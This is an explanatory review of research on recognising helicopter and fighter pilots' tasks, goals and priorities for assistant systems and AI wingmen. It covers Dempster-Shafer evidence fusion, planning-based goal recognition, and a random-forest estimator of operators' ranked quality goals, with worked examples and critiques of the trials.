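The Institute of Flight Systems at the Bundeswehr University Munich has spent years on an associate system for helicopter crews who direct several drones. One pilot flies the helicopter while the commander plans the mission and gives the drones their tasks. The software is meant to help without getting in the way, so it has to recognise what each crew member is doing. *Aufgabenzentriertes Pilotenassistenzsystem mit maschineller Tätigkeitserkennung und Workload-Abschätzung* (Honecker, 2021) describes a working prototype that recognises the crew's tasks and estimates their workload.

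The prototype collects many kinds of evidence. Cameras follow each pilot's eyes, and software matches the gaze to an object on a screen, such as the airspeed indicator or a symbol on the map. Other software registers button presses, touchscreen taps and movements of the flight controls. Microphones detect whether a pilot is speaking, but the 2017 version didn't interpret the words. The prototype uses the mission's context, such as the phase of flight or the state of the drones, mainly to rule out tasks.

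The 2017 version modeled 226 tasks and tried to detect 85 of them. The rest were abstract groupings or served other functions, such as mission planning. An engineer linked observations to tasks by hand, and tasks could inherit links from one another, so the 85 tasks had an average of 8.6 pieces of evidence each. A computer needed 40 to 80 milliseconds to process it all.

The software combines the evidence using a simplified form of Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of probability theory that separates doubt from ignorance. Each task gets three numbers that add up to 1. *Belief* measures the evidence that the pilot is doing the task, *doubt* measures the evidence that the pilot isn't, and *ignorance* is whatever remains. In ordinary probability, someone might give heads a probability of one half both for a coin they know to be fair and for a coin they have never examined. In Dempster-Shafer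 theory, heads gets a belief and a doubt of 0.5 each for the first coin, and an ignorance of 1 for the second.

Suppose the machine has to judge whether the pilot is studying the picture from the wingman's camera. The pilot is looking at the video window, which gives a belief of, say, 0.6 and leaves an ignorance of 0.4. The pilot has also just tapped the zoom button, which gives an invented belief of 0.5 and leaves an ignorance of 0.5. The question stays open only if neither piece of evidence settles it, so the combined ignorance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Neither piece of evidence gives any reason for doubt, so the remaining 0.8 is the combined belief.

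Then the software finds that the wingman's camera is off. This gives a doubt of 0.8 and an ignorance of 0.2, which conflicts with the earlier evidence. Under the theory's rule, the software multiplies each part of the old evidence by each part of the new, discards the contradictory products, and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. Here the contradictory product is belief times doubt, or 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves 0.36 to scale up.

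| Evidence so far | Belief | Doubt | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the video window | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gaze and a tap on the zoom button | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gaze, tap and a camera that is off | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

In general, if the first piece of evidence has belief p₁, doubt q₁ and ignorance r₁, and the second has p₂, q₂ and r₂, the combined belief is (p₁p₂ + p₁r₂ + r₁p₂) / (1 − p₁q₂ − q₁p₂). The Munich software counts a task as part of the pilot's current activity when the combined belief for that task stays above 0.5 for a short time. In the example, the software stops counting the task once it includes the evidence about the camera.

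This method copes well with lost sensor data. When the pilot blinks or a hand covers a camera, the method treats the gaze tracker's evidence as complete ignorance, so combining it with the other evidence doesn't change the result. The method also gives less weight to older evidence. The belief from a button press halves after a set time, and the belief removed is reassigned to ignorance.

The weak point is the source of the numbers. Experts choose some of them and experiments supply others, but a belief of 0.6 has no agreed relation to how often the software will be right. The rule also treats the pieces of evidence as independent, which they often aren't. People usually look at a button before they tap it, so the belief of 0.8 in the example partly counts the same event twice.

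### From tasks to workload

Once the software has a list of current tasks, it can estimate how hard the pilot is working. The task model scores each task on its demand for eight mental resources, which include seeing where things are, listening to speech and using the hands. The software adds up these demands with a method from psychologist Christopher Wickens, in which two tasks interfere more if they draw on the same resource. For example, reading a message while listening to the radio is easier than reading two messages at once.

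The software can also work out which small tasks the mission plan requires over the next few minutes and estimate when they will pile up. If a pilot has neglected a task, a peak in workload is coming, or something unexpected happens, the software first draws the pilot's attention to the problem. If the pilot has no capacity to spare, it simplifies the task, for example by offering a button that carries out a proposed solution. It takes over a task only if the crew can't cope and the risk is high.

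*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a simulator case in which a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off as enemy troops approached from the south. The pilot hadn't run the after-take-off checklist, which also switches on the helicopter's electronic warfare system. The software detected that the pilot was busy with two demanding tasks, flying the take-off and finding the helicopter's position on the map, so it ran the checklist itself. The pilot rated how supported they felt by the intervention at 6 out of 7.

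### What the Munich trials found

For one series of trials, the Munich researchers recruited seven military helicopter pilots, who had flown about 3,900 hours on average. The pilots trained for two days and then flew missions for three. The researchers filled the missions with sudden threats and changes of goal because experienced pilots make few mistakes under normal conditions.

Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 interventions with the crews. The pilots felt supported in 84% of them and found 87% useful, but clearly understood the type of intervention in only 78%. In several cases the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment.

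These are good results for an assistant, but they measure whether crews welcomed the help, not whether the software correctly inferred the pilot's intent. A helicopter about to land needs its landing gear down whatever the pilot is thinking about. The trials also had no comparison group flying without the associate, so they can't show how many of the mistakes the crews would have caught themselves.

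Occasionally a pilot and the associate started the same task at the same moment, which confused the pilot. Both were committed to acting before either could detect what the other was doing. A fighter and its wingman could have the same problem, and might both fire at one target while leaving the next one untouched.

Honecker tested recognition more directly by comparing the software's output with experts' records of what the pilots were doing. Over intervals of a few hundred milliseconds, the software's estimates of both tasks and mental resources deviated a lot from those records. When Honecker smoothed the output over time, it showed the broader tasks of the mission and a plausible average workload. So the method is better at identifying which part of the mission is occupying a pilot than what the pilot is doing at a given instant.

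*Clustering to Determine Interconnected Activities in Supervisory Control Tasks of Pilots* (Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2023) applied the same method in a simulated fast jet, which is closer to flying with an AI wingman. Eleven participants flew the jet while directing a drone against a building or an anti-aircraft missile site. Most were gamers or flight-simulator enthusiasts, and their average real flight experience was under four hours.

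The software broke their activity into fragments. Someone directing a drone looks back and forth between the map, the video and the flight instruments, and the software can register each glance as the start or end of a task. An expert would see a single task, such as using the drone's sensors to classify the missile site. The participant keeps that task in working memory, and no button press corresponds to it.

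Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte tried to reconstruct the participants' tasks with k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping nearby data points. After each session, participants watched a replay and marked what they had been doing. The researchers compared the clusters with these accounts by eye and scored the match. The best version averaged 9.4 out of 10, but only after a person had arranged the tasks in a sensible order. The researchers still concluded that clustering couldn't identify tasks reliably. It tended to merge short tasks, especially when participants did several at once. It also couldn't group tasks until they were over, which is too late for an assistant.

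### From actions to goals

Even a perfect list of current tasks would leave the pilot's purpose open. A pilot who studies the map may want a way home or a way around a missile site. Goal recognition starts with a list of possible goals and a *prior* for each, meaning the probability that the pilot has that goal before any action comes in. The software then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule:

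P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

G is a goal and O is the sequence of actions observed so far. P(G) is the prior. P(O | G), the *likelihood*, is the probability of seeing those actions if the pilot has that goal. P(G | O), the *posterior*, is the probability that the pilot has that goal given those actions. P(O) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every goal on the list, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

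Nobody has a table of how often pilots turn left on the way to each possible goal, so the likelihoods are hard to come by. In 2010 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed calculating them with a planner, which is software that searches for the cheapest sequence of actions leading to a goal. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, set out the formula, which apart from a scaling constant comes to:

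P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Δ is the cost of the best plan for G that fits the observations, minus the cost of the best plan for G that doesn't. If the observed actions would be a detour on the way to G, Δ is positive and the likelihood is low. If they lie on the best route, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half. The number β sets how consistently people are assumed to avoid detours.

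Suppose a pilot flies a leg north and could be heading for base or a tanker aircraft. The quickest route to base takes 20 minutes with that leg and 22 without it, so Δ is −2. The quickest route to the tanker takes 30 minutes with the leg and 24 without it, so Δ is 6. If β is 0.5 per minute, the likelihoods are about 0.73 for the base and 0.05 for the tanker. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the pilot is heading for base is 94%. If β is 0.1, which allows for a much less efficient pilot, that probability is only 61%.

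This method needs no library of plans. Engineers describe the available actions, including each one's requirements, effects and cost, and the planner builds plans from them as needed. If a pilot takes a route that no engineer considered, the software might still recognise where it leads, whereas a hand-built graph would have no entry for that route.

People still have to supply the goals, the priors and a sensible way to score plans, and that scoring is hard to define in combat. If the software scores routes by flight time but the pilot cares more about staying away from enemy radar, the pilot's best route will look like a detour.

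The method also requires a lot of computation. Ramírez and Geffner's version solves two planning problems for each goal every time the pilot acts, which makes 200 problems for five goals and 20 actions. A later version, called goal mirroring, makes one plan for each goal at the start. After each action, it plans from the pilot's current situation to each goal, adds the actions already taken, and compares the total with the original plan for that goal. It would solve 105 problems in the same example.

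### Helicopters and light aircraft

The Munich group turned to goal recognition because its earlier assistant systems depended on a mission plan. If the crew abandons the plan because the situation has changed, an assistant that still follows it is useless just when the crew could use help. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (Künzel and Schulte, 2023) proposes using automated planning to infer the pilot's current intent in helicopter crews that work with drones.

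Their concept uses partially observable Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models for making a series of decisions without seeing the whole situation. The models account for uncertainty about the environment and the course of the mission, which the simpler formula above leaves out. The system was a design in 2023, and Künzel and Schulte presented an evaluation of it at a conference in Gothenburg in June 2025, according to Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Publikationen*.

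Researchers have also tried this kind of model on a mobile robot that works beside a person. The robot's software infers what the person will need and chooses the robot's next task in the same calculation. An AI wingman that did the same could choose actions that make sense under several of the pilot's possible goals.

In *FRICO*, the Munich researchers Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam (2023) describe an assistant for people who fly ultralight aircraft alone. It first uses Dempster-Shafer theory to detect individual actions from the pilot's gaze and inputs. A planner then searches for the shortest plan that explains those actions. The planner uses a hierarchy of tasks taken from pilots' manuals, in which a large task, such as preparing to land, breaks down into smaller tasks and finally into single actions, such as holding a certain airspeed.

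The hierarchy helps because pilots follow procedures, so their first few actions often show which ones will follow. Kiam, Jamakatel and Schulte write in *Emergency in the Air* that knowing the pilot's first actions would be enough to know the intention, but that the software can observe those actions only partially. The drawback of the hierarchy is that engineers must again write down how people do things, as they did for the associates of the 1980s.

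Jamakatel, Bercher and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Intelligent Companion Systems in General Aviation*, tested hierarchical recognition on data from people flying. They attached a belief value to each recognised plan because the actions were only estimates. They found the method fast enough to run in real time and reliable enough for an assistant to understand the context. This is encouraging for an assistant that makes suggestions, since the pilot can ignore a bad one, but a wingman that acts on its own inferences would need more reliable recognition.

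### How a missing goal produces a confident mistake

Consider again the mission to find possibly hostile vessels, with three goals on the list. The pilot turns away from the search area and climbs. With some invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the search | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.21 |
| Return to base | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.71 |
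| Inspect a contact | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.17. Dividing each by this total gives the posteriors, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The turn changes the best guess from the pilot carrying on searching to the pilot going home, which is a sensible conclusion given the list.

But suppose the pilot is avoiding a thunderstorm and means to resume the search on the other side. This goal isn't on the list, so its prior is effectively zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the three listed goals, and most of it goes to the one that most resembles avoiding a storm.

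Further evidence makes the mistake worse. If the pilot keeps flying away and the software treats this as a second, independent observation with the same likelihoods, the posterior probability that the pilot is returning to base rises to about 0.95. Waiting for more certainty would therefore not stop a wingman from wrongly following the pilot home.

Adding weather avoidance to the list of possible intentions fixes this case. Suppose it has a prior of 0.20, the other priors shrink in proportion, and a pilot avoiding weather would turn away and climb with probability 0.90. The updated probabilities are then 0.57 for avoiding weather and 0.30 for returning to base. The wingman would rank the correct intention first, with enough probability left on the alternatives that it should still treat the answer as uncertain.

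Engineers can't list everything a pilot might want to do. They could add an entry for "something else", but then they would have to estimate how likely each action is when the pilot is pursuing a goal nobody specified. The machine could instead raise an alarm when none of the listed goals explains the pilot's behaviour. This would catch a pilot who flew in circles for no apparent reason, but probably not a pilot avoiding a storm if returning to base would explain the same actions well.

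The Munich method for recognising tasks is less exposed to this problem. It evaluates each task separately, so the belief values don't have to add up to a fixed total across tasks. If the pilot does something that isn't in the model, every task can end up with low belief and high ignorance. The software still couldn't identify what the pilot was doing, but the high ignorance would be a sign of that. But this method would also fail if the new activity looked like a familiar one.

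### Missing, irrational and deceptive actions

Sensors miss things, which causes the most trouble for methods that look for an exact match. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) gives an example from the computer game Minecraft, in which a player makes bread by harvesting and gathering wheat three times. A hierarchical planner called PANDA-Rec looks for a plan that begins with exactly the observed actions. If the player harvests twice before gathering anything, or a sensor misses the gathering, PANDA-Rec finds no such plan and can't recognise the goal. In a cockpit, one missed button press could have the same effect. Other hierarchical methods allow for missed actions.

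The study compared PANDA-Rec with two other systems on data from Minecraft and a disaster-management scenario. The grammar-based system treats actions like words in a sentence and looks for the goal that makes them grammatical. The analogy-based system looks for analogies with known cases. PANDA-Rec did well when it had a lot of information about the agent's internal state, and the grammar-based system did better when less was available. All three did worse when actions were missing or details were wrong, though the analogy-based system was affected least. No system did best in every test, and none of the data came from pilots.

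Wrong observations can be worse than missing ones. If the gaze tracker reports that the pilot looked at the fuel gauge when he or she looked at the clock next to it, the planner has to account for a glance that never happened. Researchers have reduced the damage by letting the planner discard an observation in exchange for a penalty.

People are also less rational than the planning methods assume, and Wilken and colleagues found that the methods struggled with human subjects for this reason. Lowering β makes a detour count less against a goal, but it also weakens the evidence from everything else the person does, as in the tanker example.

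A fighter pilot may also take a detour to fool an enemy. Suppose a pilot turns towards one group of enemy aircraft to draw them off before attacking another. The pilot wants the enemy to think the first group is the target, but a wingman with a planner that uses only the flight path would mistakenly infer the same thing.

The wingman could infer the pilot's intent better than the enemy if it had information the enemy lacks. The plan for the feint might be in the briefing, or the pilot's eyes and radar might keep returning to the second group. This is a good reason to combine activity recognition with goal recognition, and to run at least part of the software in the fighter, where the gaze data is. If the link fails, the wingman has only the stored briefing and what its own sensors detect of the pilot's flying, so its inferences are likely to be worst when it can't check them with the pilot.

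### How soon the answer arrives

A correct inference helps only if it comes early enough to act on. Wilken and colleagues illustrate this with an invented smart-home example. Someone fetches a beer, drinks it in front of the television, fetches another and finally walks to the toilet. The possible goals are making a meal, watching television, having a shower and using the toilet, each with a starting probability of 25%.

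After 28 actions, including both beers, each goal still had a probability of 25%. After four more, using the toilet and having a shower were level at just under 50%. Using the toilet became the most likely goal only with the next action, when the person reached the toilet, and rose to 88% one action later. A human observer would have guessed much sooner. Leaving out everything to do with beer made little difference to the result, because drinking beer isn't a necessary step in any plan for reaching the bathroom and so gave the planning methods no evidence about the goal.

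Pilots give similar hints in the cockpit. A pilot who checks the fuel gauge three times in a minute is probably thinking of going home. But flying home doesn't require three checks, so a planner may treat them as equally unnecessary for every goal and not infer the pilot's intent until the pilot turns.

To use such hints, Wilken and colleagues added a statistical model that learns from past observations which situations tend to come before which goals. The combination recognised the right goal much earlier than planning alone and more reliably than either method alone, and it needed very little training data. A large language model might supply some of these connections without any training on the pilot, since the link between beer and toilets is common knowledge. It might also suggest goals missing from the list, such as avoiding a storm. Tests would need to show whether it could do this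 well enough and fast enough in a cockpit.

### Models that learn from pilots

Learning from pilots is harder than learning from people at home, because the software needs many examples of pilots acting on known intentions. One approach uses a hidden Markov model, in which the pilot's intention is an unseen state that changes over time and makes some actions more likely than others. Researchers have trained such a model on cockpit inputs from people in a flight simulator, so that a virtual crew member could infer the crew's most probable current intention. Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte suggested training a classifier on the accounts their participants gave after each session. In later work, presented in May 2025, they evaluated an activity recognition system for pilots who switch between contexts.

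Peacetime recordings also contain few of the moments that matter most, such as a pilot losing contact with a wingman near a hostile ship. Pilots make thousands of ordinary landings for every time that happens. A model trained on these recordings would be best at recognising routine actions, where its help is least useful to the wingman.

*Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* (2025) cites the shortage of data and strict safety requirements as reasons for a simpler approach. Its model compares the pilot's button presses with the standard sequence for each task, scoring how well they match, whether they come in the right order and how much of the sequence they cover. The test involved ten participants, 46 buttons and five tasks, which is far less variety than in an air battle.

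This approach lets an engineer see why the software chose one task over another. It would suit a routine event such as the handover in the Swedish interviews, but would be much less useful after a lost link, for which the experts had no agreed sequence to compare with.

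## Can a machine estimate how the pilot wants the task done?

A wingman that has recognised its pilot's goal still has to choose how to pursue it, and the pilot would object to some of the options. Schneider (2020) tried to get a machine to estimate how an operator would want a task done. The work is a dissertation from the Air Force Institute of Technology, titled *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*.

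Few earlier systems had tried to estimate how a person wanted a task done. Schneider tabulated 21 examples of software that inferred people's intent. Thirteen inferred only *what* someone was doing or would do next. Six, including the Pilot's Associate, also covered some of *how* the person wanted it done, but only as part of their models of what the person was doing. One dealt only with how, and it was used to choose a search engine. The last inferred why people wanted a video.

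The dissertation assumes that operators will state the task themselves, because tasks change quickly and a mistake about them is serious. Spelling out how to do the task is more tedious. The way to do it also tends to stay the same until an event such as a new threat or a fault, which the machine can often detect itself.

### A ranked list and some limits

Schneider and Miller (2018) had already proposed a format for this kind of intent in *Operationalized Intent for Communication in Human-Agent Teams*. The format, called Operationalized Intent, consists of a ranked list of quality goals and a list of constraints. A quality goal is a criterion for how to do a task, such as saving fuel or staying manoeuvrable. Engineers and operators choose the goals in advance, and only their order changes during a mission. Of the six levels described earlier, the ranking belongs mostly to values, the level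 of priorities and trade-offs.

A constraint is a limit on what the machine may do. It is *normal* when it isn't currently affecting the machine's behaviour, *enforced* when it is, and *overridden* when the operator has told the machine to ignore it. For example, an aircraft usually shouldn't descend below a minimum safe altitude, but the operator has to override that limit to land. Operators can't override hard constraints.

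A quality goal is useful only if the machine can trade it off against other goals. "Operate safely" fails this test because nobody wants a machine to give up safety for speed, and it is also too vague to program. Schneider would split it into a constraint that forbids the aircraft from exceeding critical thresholds and a quality goal that favours staying within the normal range. The aircraft could then run its engine beyond its normal range to escape a missile, but not hard enough to destroy the engine.

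The dissertation illustrates the ranking with a surveillance mission, where the task is always to find the target, identify it, keep it in view and report. If the adversary can detect the aircraft, the operator might fly fast, to stay manoeuvrable and survive, and choose a height and distance that show enough detail in a single pass. Against a weaker adversary, the operator might fly slowly to save fuel and watch for longer, staying just far enough away that people on the ground are unlikely to see or hear the aircraft. Manoeuvrability might therefore rank first when the adversary can detect the aircraft and close to last when the adversary is weaker.

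A program called the intent agent would estimate the ranking and share it with other programs, such as the route planner and the sensor manager. Otherwise, each program might make its own estimate of what the operator cares about. Sharing one estimate would be even more useful for a pilot whose wingmen run different companies' software. The operator could also see the estimate and correct it, which is harder with an associate system that keeps its estimate of intent inside a large graph.

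### Measuring how far apart two rankings are

To score an estimate, Schneider needed a measure of the difference between two rankings of the same goals. He adapted an existing statistic, the Spearman footrule, and called the result *divergence*:

D = 2 × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / (n² − n mod 2)

Here n is the number of goals, aᵢ is the position of goal i in one ranking, and bᵢ is its position in the other. The term "n mod 2" is 1 if n is odd and 0 if it is even. The formula adds up how many places each goal moves between the rankings, then scales the total so that identical rankings score 0 and the largest possible difference scores 1. With nine goals, the denominator is 81 − 1 = 80.

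| Difference between two rankings of nine goals | Total places moved | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring goals swapped | 2 | 0.05 |
| First and fifth swapped | 8 | 0.20 |
| First and ninth swapped | 16 | 0.40 |
| Average for two random rankings | 26.7 | 0.67 |
| Whole list reversed | 40 | 1.00 |

The dissertation uses 0.4 as its main threshold, because below that value one person's top goal can't be the other's bottom goal. Two random rankings would score 0.4 or less only about 6% of the time.

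The measure gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, which suits the problem poorly. Swapping the top two goals scores only 0.05, though it could change what an aircraft does, while reversing the bottom four scores 0.20 and might change nothing. The operators in the study were also told to put irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order. If four goals were irrelevant, two operators who agreed completely about the other five would still differ by 0.125 on average. Some of the disagreement in the results therefore probably reflects only the arbitrary order of irrelevant goals.

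### Seven drone operators and three missions

The participants were four pilots and three sensor operators from an Air National Guard squadron in Michigan that flies the MQ-9. They averaged 1,489 flight hours on remotely piloted aircraft. Each flew three simulated missions at a station that let one person control the whole aircraft.

In the first mission, the operator watched a compound, dealt with a new airspace restriction, followed a man who left by car, and carried out a strike. In the second, a generator failure interrupted a search for targets, and the mission later became a search for the pilot of a lost aircraft. In the third, the operator started on the wrong side of a thunderstorm with a deadline for meeting a friendly convoy, briefly lost the data link, and finally supported the convoy in a firefight.

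The experimenters paused the simulation five to seven times in each mission, and the operator dragged the nine quality goals into order. The goals included time on station (staying in the air as long as possible), time on target (arriving on schedule), manoeuvrability, effective searching, keeping track of a target once found, and being able to attack again.

The rankings changed during every mission. They often changed little from one pause to the next, but an operator's two most different rankings in a mission were generally more than 0.4 apart. Schneider concluded that priorities evolve over several events and don't necessarily shift much after a single one.

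That may be right, but the largest gap is weak evidence for it. Five to seven rankings make 10 to 21 pairs, and the largest gap among that many pairs would be big even if the operators were just inconsistent. The study didn't measure how much a person's ranking varies when the situation stays the same.

The missions also lasted no more than 40 minutes of simulator time, and each began with full tanks, so operators had little reason to worry about fuel. They made time on station their top priority only once in the study. A fighter pilot far from a tanker would surely do so more often, but an estimator trained on these missions would have almost no examples of that choice to learn from.

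### How much the operators agreed

An estimator built for pilots in general works only if pilots have similar priorities in similar situations. Schneider compared the operators at 19 corresponding moments, and at 12 of them the typical gap between two operators was significantly above 0.4. The operators still agreed more than chance would predict at all but two moments, and those two had data from only four people.

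Agreement was lower in unfamiliar situations. The operators' rankings varied a lot at the start of the third mission, when they had to get past the storm in time to meet the convoy. The rankings were much closer by the end, when the operators had the familiar tasks of supporting troops under fire and chasing fleeing vehicles. The Swedish experts likewise agreed about the routine handover but not about the lost link. An estimator that relies on what pilots usually want will therefore probably be least reliable in unusual situations.

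For each mission, Schneider then removed the operator who disagreed most with the others, and also excluded one run spoiled by a simulator fault. The number of moments with a gap significantly above 0.4 fell from 12 to four. This shows that a few people caused much of the disagreement, but it is poor evidence that operators share a common model, since removing whoever disagrees most makes almost any group look more united.

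### How the estimator works

The simulator logged more than 115,000 events over about 10.3 hours, including the aircraft's movements, the operator's inputs, the weather and airspace restrictions. Software turned the log into snapshots four seconds apart, each with up to 113 pieces of information. Schneider labelled each snapshot with the ranking the operator had given in that situation, assuming that priorities stay the same until something disturbs them.

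The estimator was a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts snapshots with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the fuel level is above a certain figure. During training, the algorithm picks the questions that best separate snapshots with different top goals. Each branch ends in a group of similar snapshots and their rankings.

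Schneider's forest had 25 trees, each trained on a different random sample. It combined their rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each goal points for its position in every ranking and orders the goals by their totals. Nine goals can be ordered in 362,880 ways and the study had collected only 131 rankings, but the Borda count lets the forest produce an order that no operator gave.

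Schneider trained the forest on 16 of the 21 missions and tested it on the other five. Keeping all of a mission's snapshots in the same set mattered because two snapshots taken four seconds apart are nearly identical. An earlier check had split snapshots from the same mission between training and testing, which made the estimator look unrealistically accurate.

The estimator had five versions. The simplest used only data about the situation. Others added the operator's top-ranked goal, as if the operator had selected it on a screen, or the fuel level and the time left until the aircraft reached a set fuel threshold. The fullest version used all of these and the operator's identity.

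### How accurate the estimates were

When the operators gave their rankings, the median divergence between estimate and answer was 0.40 to 0.45, depending on the version. The differences between versions were not statistically significant. This is clearly better than the 0.67 expected from random rankings, but the error is still large. A divergence of 0.4 means that goals were out of place by nearly two positions on average. Across all the snapshots in the test missions, the median was 0.5, or 0.4 without the worst mission.

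Schneider also compared the estimator's errors with the operators' own disagreements. For each situation, he measured the gap between every pair of operators and took the middle half of those gaps as a baseline. An estimator that did about as well as a randomly chosen colleague would land below this range 25% of the time, within it 50% of the time and above it 25% of the time. The fullest version did better:

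| Error compared with the operators' own spread | Fullest version | Randomly chosen colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Below it (more accurate) | 40.8% | 25% |
| Within it | 42.8% | 50% |
| Above it (less accurate) | 16.4% | 25% |

So the estimate was usually at least as close to the operator's ranking as a colleague's ranking would have been, which is a meaningful result from very little data. But a random colleague's ranking is a weak baseline. An average of several people's rankings tends to be closer to each person's ranking than another individual's ranking is, because individual differences partly cancel out. A fixed list of what operators usually want at each point in the mission might therefore have beaten the same baseline, but the dissertation doesn't report that comparison.

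The fullest version also took part of the answer, the operator's top goal, as an input. Knowing that goal and ordering the other eight at random would give an average divergence of 0.525, compared with 0.67 for ordering all nine at random. Asking the pilot for one goal is still sensible, since it takes much less effort than ranking nine.

### Which cases it got wrong

The estimator did worst on two of the five test missions, one flown by operator 57 and the other by operator 53. These two operators had disagreed most with their colleagues about the same missions. Schneider had left them out of the second analysis of agreement but kept them in this test. The errors clustered around 0.4 and around 0.7, which is about what a random ranking would produce. The cluster around 0.7 came largely from these two missions.

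He writes that these operators' views were "not wrong only different". This kind of failure would be especially worrying in a wingman. The forest had mostly learned what other people wanted, so a pilot with unusual priorities would get a wingman that acted on other people's.

The estimator also missed two events that changed operators' priorities. The estimator's error jumped when the data link failed in the third mission. The snapshots contained no information about the link, so the estimator couldn't detect the failure directly. The data did include the generator failure in the second mission, but the error rose there too and the estimate didn't adjust. The generator failed only once in each run of that mission, so the forest had at most six examples to learn from.

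The estimates stayed the same from one snapshot to the next more than 80% of the time. A pilot would probably find a stable estimate easier to predict and correct than one that kept changing, but this stability also makes the estimator slow to adjust. In one part of the second mission, it took five minutes to cut its error from 0.45 to 0.2, and in air combat the situation could have changed several times by then.

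### New pilots and new missions

The test provides little evidence of how well the estimator would work for pilots it has never encountered, because Schneider split the data by mission, not by person. Each operator flew three missions, and the five test missions came from at least three operators, so at most one of those operators could have been missing from the training data. The forest had already trained on at least one mission from each of the others.

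The fullest version depends on this overlap because it uses the operator's identity, and a new pilot's identity would match nothing in the training data. The other versions might transfer better, but the study didn't test that. Researchers could easily test this with the same data by training on six operators, testing on the seventh, and repeating the process for each operator.

The missions weren't new either, because the forest's training data included at least four runs of each of the three scripts. Every mission started with full tanks and burned fuel at a nearly constant rate, so the two fuel measurements were a good indicator of how far through a script the operator was. Both were among the five inputs the fullest version used most.

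The three best versions all had this clock. The version with the clock but without the operator's top goal scored slightly better overall than the one with the top goal but no clock. Fuel can affect a pilot's priorities, but in these short missions it was probably more useful as a clue to which scripted event had just happened. A real mission has no script, so that clue would be much less useful.

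### What a ranking leaves out

Even if the wingman correctly estimates that the pilot cares more about staying hidden than about speed, it still has to decide how much speed to give up. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, route A might score 0.9 for concealment and 0.3 for speed, while route B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If concealment has a weight of 0.6 and speed 0.4, route B wins by 0.68 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, route A wins by 0.78 to 0.64, so the wingman flies a different route even though concealment ranks first in both cases.

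Constraints can help with this. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives the example of a commander ordering a ground robot that is carrying an injured soldier to "prioritise concealment over speed", within the time allowed for the mission. The time limit stops the robot from taking too long a detour to stay hidden. Schneider included constraints in the format for a similar reason, but tested only the ranking.

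Another option is to estimate the weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that balances objectives such as efficiency, its speed and its distance from people. The system uses a person's ordinary-language comments and the robot's surroundings to produce a set of numbers that adjusts how the robot navigates. The robot doesn't need retraining when the person's preferences change. But the system depends on the person saying something, and moving politely around people is much easier than air combat.

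### Later work

The research has since appeared in journals. *Intent integration for human-agent teaming* (Schneider, Miller and colleagues, 2022) is a related paper on systems engineering. *Estimating Operationalized Intent using Random Forests* (Schneider, Engle and Miller, 2022) again reports that the estimator beats the baseline drawn from the operators' variability, and describes the research as exploratory. *Assessing Quality Goal Rankings as a Method for Communicating Operator Intent* (2023) presents the operator study.

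Methods have improved a great deal since 2020. The forest made little use of radio and chat data, which included details such as who had sent a message. A language model could read the message itself, and an order to strike strongly suggests that priorities are about to change. But a better algorithm wouldn't make up for having only seven operators and three scripts. The wider problem also remains open. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), a paper on autonomous spacecraft, relays the view that adapting to human goals as they change with context is still a significant challenge.

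Nobody appears to have shown that estimating a ranking improves a mission. In the operator study, no machine acted on the rankings, and Schneider collected no data on mission performance. He proposed comparing teams that have the full intent model with teams that don't. For AI wingmen, the comparison should also include a wingman that uses a ranking set at the briefing until the pilot changes it. It would miss some changes in the pilot's priorities, but the pilot would always know which ranking it was using.

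## Is it better for the pilot to state the intent?

The wingman would have much less to infer if the pilot told it what to do. Christopher Miller, who worked on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, later developed ways for people to delegate tasks to machines explicitly. In a fighter, this would work only if the orders were nearly as short as those between human pilots.

### The trouble with guessing

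*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes simulator trials of the helicopter associate with eight pilots. In these trials, the only intent the software inferred was whether the crew was reacting to an unexpected threat. The pilots rated how often it got this right at 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "frequently". It sometimes concluded that they were reacting to a threat when they meant to carry on past it, and they rated the frequency of these false alarms at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then".

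The pilots tolerated the mistakes. They could have switched off the associate's control of their displays, but all eight left it on for their full missions. They rated their workload at 46 points with the associate, compared with 57 with only the helicopter's other advanced equipment. But a false alarm did little more than rearrange their screens, whereas an AI wingman that made the same mistake might turn to fight an enemy its pilot was trying to slip past.

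The crews mostly saw the effects of the software's guesses, not the guesses themselves, so the designers added four small buttons to each pilot's instrument panel. The buttons displayed the current mission phase and the top task the software had inferred for each pilot and for itself, and a pilot could press one to correct it. The pilots found this display very useful, which suggests that they wanted a say in what the software took their intent to be.

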